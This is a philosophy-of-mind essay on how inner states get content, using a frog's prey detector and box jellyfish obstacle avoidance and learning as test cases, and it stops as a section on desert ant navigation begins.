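*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) gives a simplified account of how a frog catches an insect. A dark speck crosses the frog's view and casts an image on its retina. The frog's nervous system goes into a state, X, whose features depend on the position and speed of the image. X makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue in a certain direction. The tongue meets the speck, the frog swallows it, and the speck turns out to be an insect. This makes the frog a little more likely to survive and breed, and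 so to pass on the mechanism.

X might represent a pattern on the retina, a small dark moving thing, a fly, or food. Around a pond these nearly always occur together, so the frog's successes there give no reason to prefer one description. In a laboratory, some can occur without the others. Here is whether X would be true or false under each description in five situations.

| If X represents | A fly passes | A lead pellet passes | Meat dangles on a thread | A projector puts a fly-like image on the retina | An electrode triggers X in the dark |
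|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a pattern on the retina | true | true | true | true | false |
| a small dark moving thing | true | true | true | false | false |
| a fly | true | false | false | false | false |
| food | true | false | true | false | false |

X occurs and the frog snaps in all five situations. An experimenter who tests them all learns what triggers X but can't rule out any of the four descriptions, because a snap at a pellet could be an accurate response to a small dark thing or a mistake about a fly. Shea points out that the same problem arises in psychology, where researchers can agree on what a system responds to and how it behaves but still disagree about what it represents. For example, they can disagree about whether certain cells in a monkey's brain represent another animal's goals or only its movements.

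Evolutionary history may not help either. Jerry Fodor objected that if nearly all the small dark moving things in the frog's habitat were flies, natural selection favoured snapping at small dark moving things just as much as snapping at flies. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, an essay on her differences with Daniel Dennett, Ruth Millikan grants that what selection favoured a trait for is often vague or ambiguous, but she thinks that the vagueness is local and that most contents are determinate within fairly narrow limits.

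### How four theories choose

Fred Dretske's 1981 theory explains content in terms of information. A signal carries the information that something is F if, by a law of nature, the signal occurs only when something is F. Since pellets trigger X as reliably as flies do, X can't carry the information that a fly is there, and "small dark moving thing" is a better fit. But the theory has trouble with error. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* raises the question of how a signal could ever misrepresent F if the probability of F given the signal has to be 1.

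Dretske later added function, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, but it makes all four candidates possible contents again, since X indicates all of them in the wild. He discussed the problem using magnetic bacteria, which normally avoid oxygen. A bar magnet can lead them up into water that kills them. Their inner magnets might then be misrepresenting the oxygen or correctly representing the magnetic field, and Dretske thought there was no fact of the matter for such a simple organism. An organism can represent the distant condition once it has several ways of detecting it, or can learn new ones, because then no single kind of stimulation is common to all of those ways. A frog that finds flies by one kind of visual signal would hardly qualify, so on this view X may have no determinate content.

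Millikan starts with the mechanism that uses the state, which in the frog is the tongue-snapping mechanism. Its function is to catch prey, and X represents whatever had to be in front of ancestral frogs for snapping to benefit them. A pale fly would have fed them as well as a dark fly, so the content includes edibility but not darkness. Millikan first gave the content as "edible bug" and later as "frog food", as Withrington recounts in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same rule to vervet monkeys' alarm calls. A call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive.

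It is hard to make this rule stop at food. Karen Neander raised the problem with the male hoverfly, whose mate detector, according to Millikan, represents female hoverflies. But a mating only helps to spread the detector if the female is fertile and lives long enough to reproduce. By Millikan's own rule, then, the detector should represent fertile females that won't be eaten soon. Millikan replied that the detector isn't sensitive to any natural sign of fertility. Withrington thinks this reply fails, because by "sensitive" Millikan means only "correlated", and on the occasions that mattered to selection the detector's activity did correlate with fertility. Paul Pietroski's objection uses imaginary animals, the kimus, which like red things and so climb towards a red hilltop, where their predators, the snorfs, happen not to go. Millikan accepts that a kimu's inner state represents a snorf-free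 area, even though no kimu could tell a snorf from anything else. (On the frog itself, Bergman notes, Millikan offered a different view in 2023.)

Neander looks instead at what the detector was selected to respond to. She holds that its signal represents a small dark moving thing in the frog's case and, in the toad's, a small thing moving in the direction of its length. Her reason is that neuroscientists explain how a toad catches prey by working out which features its visual system picks up and how it processes them, without referring to nutrition. A drawback of her view is that a frog that swallows a pellet hasn't made a mistake about what was there, although people are inclined to say it has.

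Withrington also thinks that Neander misreads the science. Ewert wrote about toads recognising *prey* by its size and movement. Withrington's own rule combines the two approaches: the content must both make the response worthwhile and be among the normal causes of the state. A prey animal meets both conditions, but its nutritional value fails the second because it doesn't excite any cell in the frog's eye. The rule neatly stops the content from sliding from bugs to food to fertile females. Ewert's wording gives the argument little support, though. When he described a toad as taking a dummy for prey, he may have meant only that the toad made prey-catching movements towards it, which nobody disputes.

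Shea's theory bases content on the correlation that directly explains the system's success, without relying on some further correlation. X correlates with a pattern on the retina, but this helps the frog only because the pattern correlates with something in front of the frog that is good to eat. According to Withrington, Shea therefore includes being nutritious in the content. However, this result depends on how one describes the frog's task. The correlation with food directly explains success if the task is to get food, but the correlation with small moving things does so if the task is to get small moving things into the stomach. Selection reinforced both outcomes together. Shea does not expect a theory to remove all such indeterminacy in so simple an animal.

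### Why the fly and not the light

So far no one has defended "a pattern on the retina" as what X represents, but it is hard to rule out. Light from the fly reaches the eye, an image forms, the retina's cells respond and X follows. X correlates with every step in this process, but better with the image than with the fly, because an image without a fly triggers X and a fly without an image does not. The distality problem is to explain why X should still represent the fly. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in the primary visual cortex. A cell there that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture, and it might represent any of the three.

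The frog's convexity detectors make the problem worse, because they respond to the angle that an object takes up in the visual field. On the hemisphere that Lettvin and colleagues used, one degree was about 3 millimetres, and an object 3 centimetres across takes up the same angle at ten times the distance. A single fibre therefore can't distinguish a nearby fly from a much larger animal at a distance. David Ingle found that whole frogs do better, because their choice of prey depends on its actual size as well as on the angle.

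The main reason to think X represents the fly rather than the retinal image is that X's function is to guide the tongue, and the tongue goes to where the fly is. A frog that received the right retinal images but had no flies to catch would starve. Also, if X represented only the retinal image, it would be accurate almost whenever the eye was working, so most of the mistakes a frog can make in hunting would not count as misrepresentation.

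Millikan can easily conclude that the detector represents something outside the frog rather than the image on its retina, because the tongue strike feeds the frog only if prey is there. Shea reaches the same conclusion by requiring that content directly explain the behaviour's success. This conclusion is harder for Neander to reach, because she ties content to causes, and the image causes the detector to fire just as the fly does. She answers that the visual system was selected to respond to the image *as a way of* responding to the thing outside, and not the reverse. Artiga and Peter Schulte have both criticised her attempts to make content determinate. Another proposal appeals to perceptual constancy, which is a stable response to a distant thing while its image varies. The box jellyfish is a better test of this proposal than the frog.

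### A pellet on the tongue

Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past a healthy frog and the frog swallows it. On Millikan's theory X was false because the pellet wasn't food, and on Withrington's it was false because the pellet wasn't a prey animal. X was also false on Shea's theory if X's content includes being nutritious. On Neander's theory X was true, and the frog was just unlucky that the pellet wasn't food. X was also true on Dretske's 1981 theory, but his later theory gives no definite answer.

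Neander's account allows for error. On her account, a toad with a damaged pretectum misrepresents a crosswise bar when it lunges at it. A healthy frog that snaps at a projected image also misrepresents it, so error doesn't require a malfunction. She denies only that the frog's eye can be wrong about nutrition, which it has no means of detecting.

Bergman suggests that we stop trying to choose between "there is a speck flitting by" and "there is an insect flitting by", because X can have both contents. The two are compatible, and each describes one respect in which the present catch can resemble the catches that kept the mechanism in existence. When the speck is a pellet, the first content is true and the second is false. Both contents also help to explain why the frog snaps, since X raises the probability of a speck and of an insect, and snapping makes sense given either.

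One objection is that truth is supposed to be all or nothing. Bergman replies that correctness for an inner state need not be the same thing as truth, but this reply is incomplete, since we normally describe what a state gets right with a true sentence. The account also risks giving the state too many contents. Every past catch fits the description "an insect before next Tuesday or a pellet afterwards", and Bergman has to exclude such descriptions by distinguishing natural from artificial resemblances. That seems fair, because most of philosophy needs the same distinction. In earlier work Bergman compared this indeterminacy to the vagueness of words like "bald", but later concluded that the two are probably different phenomena.

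Others still hope for a single answer. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, argues that Millikan's theory leaves content indeterminate, and proposes a way to derive a unique cluster of properties that some natural mechanism keeps together. In flies, for instance, smallness, darkness, movement and food value go together because flies are a biological kind. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, finds the existing solutions inadequate and offers another based on explanation. For the pellet, Bergman's position has the advantage of matching the evidence. Once we have specified what triggers X, what X makes the frog do and why frogs have it, translating X as "speck" or "insect" makes no difference to what we predict.

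### Warm hands and useful labels

On all these theories, X represents something outside the frog. Kathleen Akins argued in 1996 that a sense might not work that way, using temperature as her example. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Receptors in the skin respond both to its temperature and to how fast that temperature is changing, and their numbers vary across the body. This would be a poor design for a thermometer, but it makes sense if the purpose is to protect the body. Akins calls such a sensory system "narcissistic", meaning that it registers how conditions affect the animal instead of recording a property of the world. Perhaps X, likewise, only signals that now is a good time to snap.

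Van Westen (2023), in *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception*, agrees that the system exists to keep the body at a safe temperature and prevent tissue damage, but argues that it still represents temperatures. A representation has to carry information that the larger system uses for its tasks, but it need not be a faithful copy. Van Westen distinguishes three things that the system represents: the body's core temperature, the temperature of the skin at a particular place, and the temperature of an object.

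A simpler reply is that a sense can also misrepresent how things stand for the animal. Menthol makes the skin feel cool without cooling it, and that feeling is mistaken whether its content is "this skin is cold" or "this skin is losing heat dangerously fast". Similarly, what counts as food for a frog depends on frogs, but a pellet still isn't food. Still, Akins's argument gives good reason not to assume that a sense represents the quantity a physicist would measure.

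Frances Egan's challenge is more general. On her view, a computational theory attributes a mathematical function to a mechanism, such as one that takes light intensities as inputs and gives the positions of sharp changes as outputs. Descriptions like "fly" are a gloss that the theorist adds to connect the computation with something the animal does. Different purposes call for different glosses. A researcher studying the retina's wiring might write "small dark moving thing" and one studying ponds might write "food", but neither would have discovered a fact that the other missed.

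One reply is that facts independent of any interpreter constrain the gloss. Nobody could usefully gloss X as "heron", because X sends the tongue towards flies and was feeding frogs that way long before anyone studied them. Shea adds that neuroscientists need such facts to understand why a given pattern of activity produces a given behaviour. Egan can accept that real relations limit the choice of gloss while insisting that a choice remains. The frog case supports her on the choice between "small dark moving thing" and "food", but not on location, because every plausible gloss has to include where the thing is.

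### What is there, and where

In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs, rotated their eyes by 180 degrees and let the nerves grow back. The frogs could see again, but when a lure appeared above them they struck downwards, and practice didn't help. Lettvin and colleagues later cut the nerve and let it regrow without rotating the eye. Neighbouring fibres are thoroughly jumbled within the nerve, but in the tectum they form an orderly map of the retina, with one layer for each of the four kinds of fibre. About three months after the cut, the fibres had returned to their old places in the map and to the right layers. So in a frog with a rotated eye, each part of the retina still connects to its original place in the tectum and triggers a strike in its original direction, which is now wrong.

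On any of the theories that give X a content in the world outside, Sperry's frogs misrepresent where the lure is. Information alone doesn't account for this. Baker and colleagues make the point with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, whose visual states carry as much information as anyone else's but who reaches to the wrong side. The error comes from how the rest of the system uses the state. (The tectal map corresponds in structure to directions around the frog, but as with the layout of the visual cortex, the animal may make no use of that correspondence.)

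So the minimal content has to include a direction. The serious candidates for the rest are "small dark moving thing" and "food". Neither implies the other, since a moving pellet isn't food and a dead fly is food but doesn't move. "Small dark moving thing in that direction" is enough to explain every snap, including the ones at pellets. It also explains why frogs get fed, given that most such things near a pond are insects. We would have reason to add "food" if some later process treated an inedible catch as a mistake and corrected X itself. Toads learn to refuse bumblebees after a sting. If a trained toad's prey cells still fire at a bumblebee and only its response has changed, then the content about what is good to eat belongs to some later state. If the prey cells themselves stop firing for bumblebees but still fire for flies, then "small dark moving thing" is not enough.

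The word "thing" may also be more than the evidence requires. P. F. Strawson used the term "feature-placing" for sentences such as "it is raining here", which put a feature at a place without picking out any individual that has it, and Austen Clark later used the idea to describe sensation. X's content could likewise be closer to "small, dark and moving, over there" than to "that fly is over there". A frog can hit a fly without representing it as the same fly from moment to moment. The convexity detectors fit this reading. A fibre keeps firing at an object that has moved into its field and stopped, but a tenth of a second of darkness ends the firing for good, even though the object is still there when the light returns.

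But Lettvin and colleagues also observed that a frog remembers a moving thing as long as it stays in view and nothing distracts the frog. The frog may be remembering that particular thing, or only the place it occupies. To find out, an experimenter could let a frog begin to follow one of two identical dummies and then make the dummies' paths cross. If the frog reliably stayed with the dummy it had started on, even when the other was easier to reach, its inner state would have to pick out an individual object rather than just a place.

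## The box jellyfish that steers around mangrove roots

A nearby fly and a distant heron can cast images of the same width on a frog's retina. Every eye has this problem, because any image could have come from many different scenes. The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that dealing with this ambiguity separates perception from mere sensitivity to stimulation. When a friend walks away, her image on your retina shrinks, but she doesn't seem to get smaller. A sheet of white paper still looks white when you carry it into the shade. These are examples of perceptual constancy.

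On Burge's view, a sense must have constancies to represent things in the world and be wrong about them. Otherwise it only registers what reaches the body. The cricket's ultrasound detector would fall below what he calls the lower border of representation. He thinks some arthropods, such as bees and jumping spiders, have constancies and therefore perceive. He treats consciousness as a separate matter, so an animal could perceive how far away something is without feeling anything.

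Arnellos and Moreno (2021) adopt much of this view in *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, but they look for the border in a simpler animal, a jellyfish less than a centimetre across.

### Twenty-four eyes and no brain

The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* lives in Caribbean mangrove swamps and feeds on copepods, tiny crustaceans that gather in the shafts of light between the prop roots. The jellyfish's skin is one cell thick and the roots are rough or sharp, so a collision can injure it.

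The animal has 24 eyes in four clusters called rhopalia, one on each side of its box-shaped bell. Each cluster has six eyes and about 1,000 nerve cells, and hangs from a flexible stalk. A heavy crystal at the bottom of the cluster keeps the eyes level when the animal tilts. Four of the six eyes are simple pits and slits, and the other two have lenses, much like the eyes of vertebrates. The upper lens eye looks up through the water's surface and helps the animal find its way back to the mangroves. The lower one looks down and inwards, through the transparent bell, at the water on the far side.

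The jellyfish uses its lower lens eyes to avoid roots. These lenses focus behind the retina, so the image is blurred, with a resolution of only 10 to 20 degrees (a fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees). The blur suits the jellyfish because it removes small, fast things such as copepods, which it catches by touch, and leaves large, slow things such as roots.

Box jellyfish have one integrating centre in each quarter of the body instead of a brain, as *Setting the Pace* describes. A ring nerve and looser nerve nets connect the four centres. Arnellos and Moreno trace the path from a root to a turn. Light from the root reaches the retina of a lower lens eye. The retina probably does most of the visual processing, since the animal has no higher visual centres. It then sends a signal to the pacemaker, a group of nerve cells that sets the swimming rhythm and sits in the same cluster as the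 eye. Each pacemaker signal produces one contraction of the bell. The cluster with a root in view probably takes control by resetting the other three pacemakers.

The bell then beats faster, and it contracts later on the side facing the root. A thin muscular sheet, the velarium, narrows the opening at the bottom of the bell. During a turn this opening bulges towards the root, so the animal pushes water out on that side and swims away.

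In *Velarium control and visual steering in box jellyfish*, Petie, Garm and Nilsson (2013) filmed this last step. They used gentle suction to hold each animal in place inside a 5-centimetre tank whose four walls were light panels. When they switched off one panel, the opening usually bulged towards it and was centred in only 10 per cent of contractions. When they switched off all four, it was centred in 57 per cent and pointed in random directions in the rest. In animals with only one cluster of eyes left, the off-centre openings pointed in roughly the same direction whichever of three panels they darkened. The animal's direction of turn therefore seems to depend largely on which cluster responds.

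### Stripes on a tank wall

Arnellos and Moreno rely mainly on experiments that Anders Garm, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, and colleagues published in 2013. Garm's group put jellyfish one at a time into a round tank 16 centimetres across and changed the pattern on its wall. Some patterns had grey and white stripes, each 2 centimetres wide, about the width of many mangrove roots. The stripes were vertical, slanted at 45 degrees or horizontal, and the grey came in five shades.

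The experimenters measured contrast as the difference between the light reflected by the white and grey stripes, divided by the sum of the two. At the highest contrast, 0.93, the grey reflected about 4 per cent as much light as the white. At the lowest, 0.17, it reflected about 71 per cent. They also used plain grey walls, each matched to the average brightness of a striped one.

Each animal saw all five shades of one pattern in random order. Eight animals saw the vertical stripes, eight saw the plain walls, and ten saw each of the other patterns. Garm and colleagues counted an avoidance whenever an animal swam towards the wall, beat faster and turned through at least 120 degrees within two or three contractions. These are the averages for vertical stripes:

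| Contrast | Distance kept from wall (cm) | Avoidances per minute | Distance at which avoidance began (cm) | Apparent width of a stripe at that distance (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 49 |
| 0.27 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 44 |
| 0.39 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 38 |
| 0.71 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0.93 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 27 |

At the highest contrast, the animals began to turn when a stripe covered about 25 degrees of their view, whatever its orientation. The narrowest image that triggered an avoidance covered 15 degrees, which fits the known resolution of the eye. Orientation mattered at intermediate contrasts. At a contrast of 0.71, for example, the animals avoided vertical stripes 1.9 times a minute and horizontal ones 0.8 times.

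The jellyfish almost never turned in front of the plain walls, and they often touched the glass. The darkest plain wall was as dark overall as the stripes they avoided best, so darkness alone doesn't explain the avoidance. Arnellos and Moreno also cite electrical recordings in which a dark bar moving across the view sharply raised the pacemaker's rate, while an equal dimming of the whole view had no effect. The animal needs spatial information, meaning differences in light between parts of the scene.

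The response grew gradually with contrast, although Garm and colleagues had expected a threshold, with no response below a certain contrast and a full response above it. They suggested that higher contrast might make it more certain that something is there, or that the animal might be using contrast to judge distance, because things fade with distance in murky water. Both explanations could be true. In a photograph of the habitat, the group measured a contrast of 0.39 for the nearest of four roots and 0.15 for the farthest.

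### The argument for representation

Arnellos and Moreno adopt the second explanation and build an argument on it in three steps.

The first step is constancy. A 2-centimetre root 4.5 centimetres away covers about 25 degrees, and so does a 4-centimetre root 9 centimetres away, so an eye that measured only apparent width could not distinguish them. Contrast can help, because the farther root will normally be fainter. Arnellos and Moreno describe this using Peter Schulte's account of constancy, which requires a mechanism to draw on an ambiguous variable and a second variable that helps resolve the ambiguity. Here, the width of the image is an ambiguous guide to the root's size because it also depends on distance, and contrast helps because it carries information about distance. They call the result a primitive constancy, since contrast is only a rough guide to distance and the response weakens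 as contrast falls.

The second step is decoupling, meaning that an inner state is partly independent of the stimulation arriving at that moment. Two filters seem to work in parallel in the retina, one smoothing out small and fast-moving things and the other favouring vertical edges. Arnellos and Moreno argue that the retina combines the results into a single pattern of activity, and that this pattern controls the turn, rather than the firing of any one cell. The pattern takes just over a tenth of a second to form. They count it as decoupled because the animal's own processing helps to determine it, but they don't claim that the animal can use it offline.

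In their third step, parts of the pattern are supposed to correspond to the obstacle's size, shape and distance, and the animal avoids the obstacle better when the correspondence is closer. If, in murky water, the eye responded to a dark, upright root with a pattern suited to a pale, slanted one, the animal would turn too late or not at all.

They take the content to be roughly that an obstacle of a certain size and shape is at a certain distance. They think constancy and correspondence need each other. Burge was right that an eye that has to estimate distant causes can get them wrong, but in their view the estimate has accuracy conditions only because the resulting state is supposed to match something. A system with correspondence but no constancy would be a mere detector. This is their answer to Nirshberg and Shapiro, who think detectors and structural representations differ only in degree.

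Arnellos and Moreno compare *Tripedalia* with another jellyfish, *Aglantha digitale*, which has no vision. When an approaching predator shakes the water, hair-like cells send a spike directly into a giant nerve fibre around the bell, and the animal shoots upwards. Each strength of vibration has its own fixed effect, so they argue that an account of the causal chain leaves nothing for content to explain. They reject the liberal view, on which this reflex would also involve a representation. *Tripedalia*, by contrast, responds differently to the same root at different distances, and it can respond in the same way to obstacles of different shapes.

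Arnellos and Moreno connect this difference with the philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between actual-sequence and robust-process explanations. A historian gives an actual-sequence explanation of the First World War by describing the assassination in Sarajevo and what followed day by day. Another historian might give a robust-process explanation, arguing that the alliances and the arms race would have led to war anyway, through one crisis or another. Arnellos and Moreno say that the actual sequence is the most general explanation available for *Aglantha*, but that there is a more general one for *Tripedalia*. It refers to the match between the animal's inner state and the root, and it covers roots of many sizes seen from many distances and angles.

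### Size or nearness?

The evidence for size constancy is weak. Arnellos and Moreno point out that the jellyfish ignores distant objects at least 2 centimetres wide but avoids very close objects only 1 centimetre wide, and they conclude that its eye is more than a simple trigger. But a simple trigger set to go off at 25 degrees of visual angle would do the same. It would respond to a 2-centimetre root at 4.5 centimetres and to a 1-centimetre root at 2.25 centimetres.

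Garm's group found much the same pattern in an earlier experiment, published in 2007. A gentle current carried jellyfish towards coloured cylinders 1 or 2 centimetres wide. The animals came closer to the thin cylinders before turning, but the apparent width at which they turned did not differ significantly between the two sizes. Their behaviour depended on the angle the cylinder covered, and they didn't correct for its real size.

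The effect of contrast is evidence against the idea that the jellyfish estimates an obstacle's size. If a dark image and a faint image are both 30 degrees wide, and faintness indicates distance, then the faint image comes from something farther away and therefore larger. An animal that estimated size this way and avoided large things would turn away more readily from the faint image, but the jellyfish turns away more readily from the dark one. Its behaviour makes more sense if it is responding to how near the obstacle is, since a wide image and a dark image are both signs of nearness.

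This is also what the animal needs, because it only has to turn when a root is close. If it avoided every large root in view, it would have trouble staying in the light shafts where it feeds.

So perhaps the jellyfish has a constancy for nearness. Contrast would then be a second clue to nearness, rather than a way of correcting for something else, as it would be in Schulte's pattern. But constancy is defined only as a stable response to a distant property while the image varies, and a combination of clues could provide that.

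But a detector with two inputs could produce the same results. Suppose the animal turns whenever a stripe's apparent width in degrees exceeds 51 minus 25 times its contrast. This rule comes within 4 degrees of all five averages in the table. A circuit could follow it by adding two signals and comparing the sum with a threshold. A smoke alarm that needed less smoke when its heat sensor was warm would work the same way. Arnellos and Moreno could reply that a primitive constancy mechanism is a circuit of this kind. If so, such constancy is easy to build and gives little reason to say that the jellyfish represents anything if the smoke alarm doesn't.

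The rule would also work equally well if contrast affected only the animal's certainty that something was there. The experimenters painted the contrast on the tank wall, so it didn't change with distance as it does in a swamp. A better experiment would use murky water and dark roots 1, 2 and 4 centimetres wide. If the animals turned at nearly the same distance from all three, despite the large differences in image width, that would be good evidence of constancy. If they turned at the same apparent width each time, there would be no constancy to explain.

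Simpler cues also affect steering. When Petie and colleagues showed the jellyfish a plain dark panel, which looks very little like a root, the bell's opening changed shape. According to *Contrast and rate of light intensity decrease control directional swimming* (2013), the animals swim in a better-defined direction when the stimulus has high contrast or darkens quickly. Neither result rules out a richer process for roots, but an animal could change direction when one side of its view goes dark without recognising an object.

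### What the match explains

The second and third steps of the argument both concern a pattern in the retina that nobody has observed. Arnellos and Moreno acknowledge that little is known about how a box jellyfish's retina processes an image. They infer the pattern from how the animal swims, then use it to explain that same behavior. They may be right, but we still wouldn't know which parts of the pattern correspond to what, or whether later processing responds to any relation among those parts.

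A delay of a tenth of a second is also poor evidence of decoupling, because any device that averages its input over time has a delay. Facchin's smoke alarm with a capacitor has a much longer one. It would be more convincing if the same image produced different inner states on different occasions, depending on something else in the animal.

Artiga's test requires an experimenter to weaken the correspondence while leaving everything else alone. Garm and colleagues changed the obstacle instead. The jellyfish avoided faint stripes less well than dark ones, but we would expect the same of any detector given a weak stimulus. A smoke alarm responds poorly to thin smoke, but not because relations among its states have stopped matching relations among fires. Arnellos and Moreno predict that a less similar pattern would make avoidance worse, but they don't report an experiment that tests this.

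The comparison with *Aglantha* doesn't fill the gap in the argument. A predator shakes the water less when it is farther away, so *Aglantha*, too, might ignore a distant fish but flee from the same fish when it is close. Many different predators could also trigger the same escape, and a general explanation of why *Aglantha* survives would cover all of them. *Tripedalia* copes with more varied stimuli, but that looks like a difference of degree.

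The stripe experiments therefore support little more than the claim that the eye's states satisfy DEF1, the weakest of Artiga's definitions. The states occur in roughly the right circumstances, and the animal uses them to avoid roots. Stronger states correlate with nearer obstacles, but a list pairing each state with its own effect on the bell would explain the behaviour equally well, as Artiga argued about photoreceptors.

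Steering is a better place to look for relations that matter. When Petie and colleagues turned the animals so that the dark panel faced the corner between two clusters of eyes, the opening bulged towards that corner. Since a single remaining cluster gave roughly one direction, the intermediate direction probably depends on more than one cluster. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one cluster takes control. If some later process compares the clusters' signals, the animal might meet DEF3, because the relation between the signals would help to set the direction. An experimenter could test this by stimulating two clusters separately, varying the signals' relative strength, and seeing whether the opening moved gradually from one side to the next.

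### Learning from collisions

In 2023 Jan Bielecki of Kiel University, Garm and colleagues showed that the box jellyfish *Tripedalia* can learn by association. Arnellos and Moreno had written in 2021 that the nervous system of box jellyfish certainly lacked the capacity for memory and associative learning.

The researchers started from a problem the jellyfish face in the wild. Tides and algae can quickly change how clear the water is, so a faint root may be distant in clear water or near in murky water. An animal that relies on contrast has to find out which. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Garm on the problem: "How is today's water quality? How is the contrast changing today?"

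Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* describes an experiment in which Bielecki's team put 12 jellyfish in a round tank with faint grey and white stripes on its wall and filmed them for about seven minutes. At first the animals swam into the wall, as if the stripes were distant roots. By the last couple of minutes, their average distance from the wall had risen from about 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres, and their collisions had fallen from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute. Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain* reports that three to five bumps were enough for the jellyfish to learn to avoid the wall.

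The team also used two other walls. Animals surrounded by bold black and white stripes avoided the wall from the start, so they had no collisions to learn from. Those surrounded by plain grey kept bumping into it. The animals improved only when they could see the wall and also bumped into it.

These results alone don't prove that the jellyfish learned to associate the stripes with the knocks. A few knocks might make a jellyfish more responsive to everything it sees. It would then avoid faint stripes it had ignored before, while an equally alert animal in a plain grey tank would still have nothing to avoid. Psychologists call this sensitization, and it doesn't involve connecting one event with another.

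The team's other experiment tests this possibility. They cut clusters of eyes off the animals and placed the clusters in front of a screen showing faint grey bars, which they did not respond to at first. During training, an electrode delivered a weak pulse in place of a bump. Afterwards the clusters responded to the bars with the kind of signal that accompanies a sharp turn in a whole animal. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that five training sessions were enough, and that the pacemaker was no more responsive than usual when the bars and pulses did not come together. Extra alertness caused by the pulses would have shown up in both conditions.

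Jellyfish are less centralised than most animals, which makes it less surprising that a severed cluster of eyes can learn. Cunningham, Anderson and Weissbourd (2024), in *Jellyfish for the study of nervous system evolution and function*, note that body parts cut from a jellyfish go on producing the behaviour appropriate to that part. How the four clusters share what one of them has learned remains to be tested.

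*Associative learning* (2023), a commentary in the journal that published the study, accepts the result. It says that no one had previously convincingly demonstrated operant conditioning, or learning to do something for a desired outcome, in Cnidaria, the group that includes jellyfish, corals and sea anemones. Others were more cautious. Björn Brembs, a neurobiologist at the University of Regensburg, told Science News that he wanted to see more animals tested, because the study used few and their performance varied. Catharine Rankin, a neuroscientist at the University of British Columbia, told Scientific American that she wanted to know whether trained animals stop avoiding the stripes once the bumps stop.

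Flatworm research gives a reason for caution about the jellyfish result. In 1955 James McConnell and Robert Thompson reported that they had conditioned flatworms with light and electric shocks, and a famous series of memory experiments followed. More recently, *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reported unsuccessful attempts to condition both species using historical and modern versions of the method. The jellyfish result is supported by more than a single behavioural measure, since the findings from whole animals and isolated clusters agree.

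### What learning adds

Learning matters here because Artiga uses associative learning as his example of something that meets DEF2. His bees in the painted garden foraged worse because the connection between their inner states did not match any lasting link in the world.

Artiga supports this by noting that animals learn some connections more easily than others. Pigeons associate food more readily with a light than with a tone, but danger more readily with a tone than with a light. This makes sense if learning is adapted to pick up causes, because an animal should need less evidence for a link that is likely to be causal. He allows that the connection might correspond only to a strong correlation, since his argument works as long as the connection matches some objective relation.

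The same reasoning applies to the jellyfish, where one vehicle is the state that faint stripes produce and the other is the state that a bump produces. Training strengthens the connection between these states, which helps the animal because the connection matches a link in the world between faint stripes and collisions in that tank. If the experimenters moved the trained animal to clear water, where faint roots are far away, that link would no longer hold, and the same connection would make the animal turn for no reason and perhaps leave a good feeding place.

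This gives the jellyfish a better claim to a structural representation than its retina does, but the representation is not the one Arnellos and Moreno proposed. It represents a link between two kinds of event, and its vehicles need not resemble a root's size or shape. Like the bees' learning, it probably meets DEF2 but no stronger definition. Artiga himself regards associative learning as a sign that DEF2 is too weak. People who want a special category for map-like states had something more complex in mind than a link between two events.

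Learning also provides better evidence for decoupling. The same faint bars reach the same eye before and after training, but the cluster's output differs because of the training. The output is therefore partly independent of the current stimulus, which the tenth-of-a-second delay could not show.

The jellyfish may be adjusting how it converts contrast into nearness, as Garm's remark about the day's water suggests, rather than learning a separate fact about faint stripes. An experimenter could check this by training jellyfish with one shade of grey and testing them with others. Jellyfish that had recalibrated would turn earlier at every contrast that had previously let them come too close, while those that had learned only about the training shade would keep their old distance from noticeably darker or lighter stripes. Recalibration would be much stronger evidence than shade-specific learning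 that contrast serves as a cue to distance, and it would give Arnellos and Moreno's first step some of the support it lacks.

It would also affect how we interpret the 2013 results. Each animal in that experiment spent 20 minutes in front of walls of differing contrast, long enough to learn from a few bumps. The random order spread any learning across the five contrasts, but the averages may still combine the animals' initial ability with what they learned during the experiment.

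The content "something close on this side" is enough to explain the turn. These experiments can't support the more detailed content "an obstacle of a certain size and shape at a certain distance", because nearness can explain whatever size would explain, and the preference for vertical edges may only be a way of picking out roots. The simpler content can still be false, as it is when an experimenter shows a severed cluster a picture of a bar. And when an untrained jellyfish swims into a faintly striped wall, its visual system has failed to indicate something close.

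A description in terms of the image alone, such as "wide dark stripe on this side", fits less well. With the frog, we had no clear reason to include what happens after the tongue strikes, because it was uncertain whether a bad catch would change the prey detector itself or only the frog's response to it. In the jellyfish, a bump changes the output of the cluster that contains the eye. Learning corrected the animal's coming too close to a wall, since nothing was wrong with the image before the bump.

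But the researchers recorded the cluster's output after the signal had reached the pacemaker, so training could have changed the retina or its connection to the pacemaker. If recordings showed that the retina responded to faint bars the same way before and after training, the retinal state might represent only a pattern of light and dark, and the signal that drives the bell would be what represents "something close".

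## The desert ant's home vector and the fruit fly's compass

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* runs towards a nest it can't see, whereas a box jellyfish turns away from a root in front of it. The nest is an inconspicuous hole in a North African salt pan. The ant forages alone for insects that have died in the heat, and it lays no scent trail. Its outward path winds about, sometimes over hundreds of metres, but once it has picked up food it heads straight home.

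The desert ant finds its way back to the nest by path integration. It adds up its own movements to keep a running estimate of the distance and direction home. Biologists call this estimate the home vector. Spiders, crabs, rodents and people can navigate this way too.

### Adding up a walk

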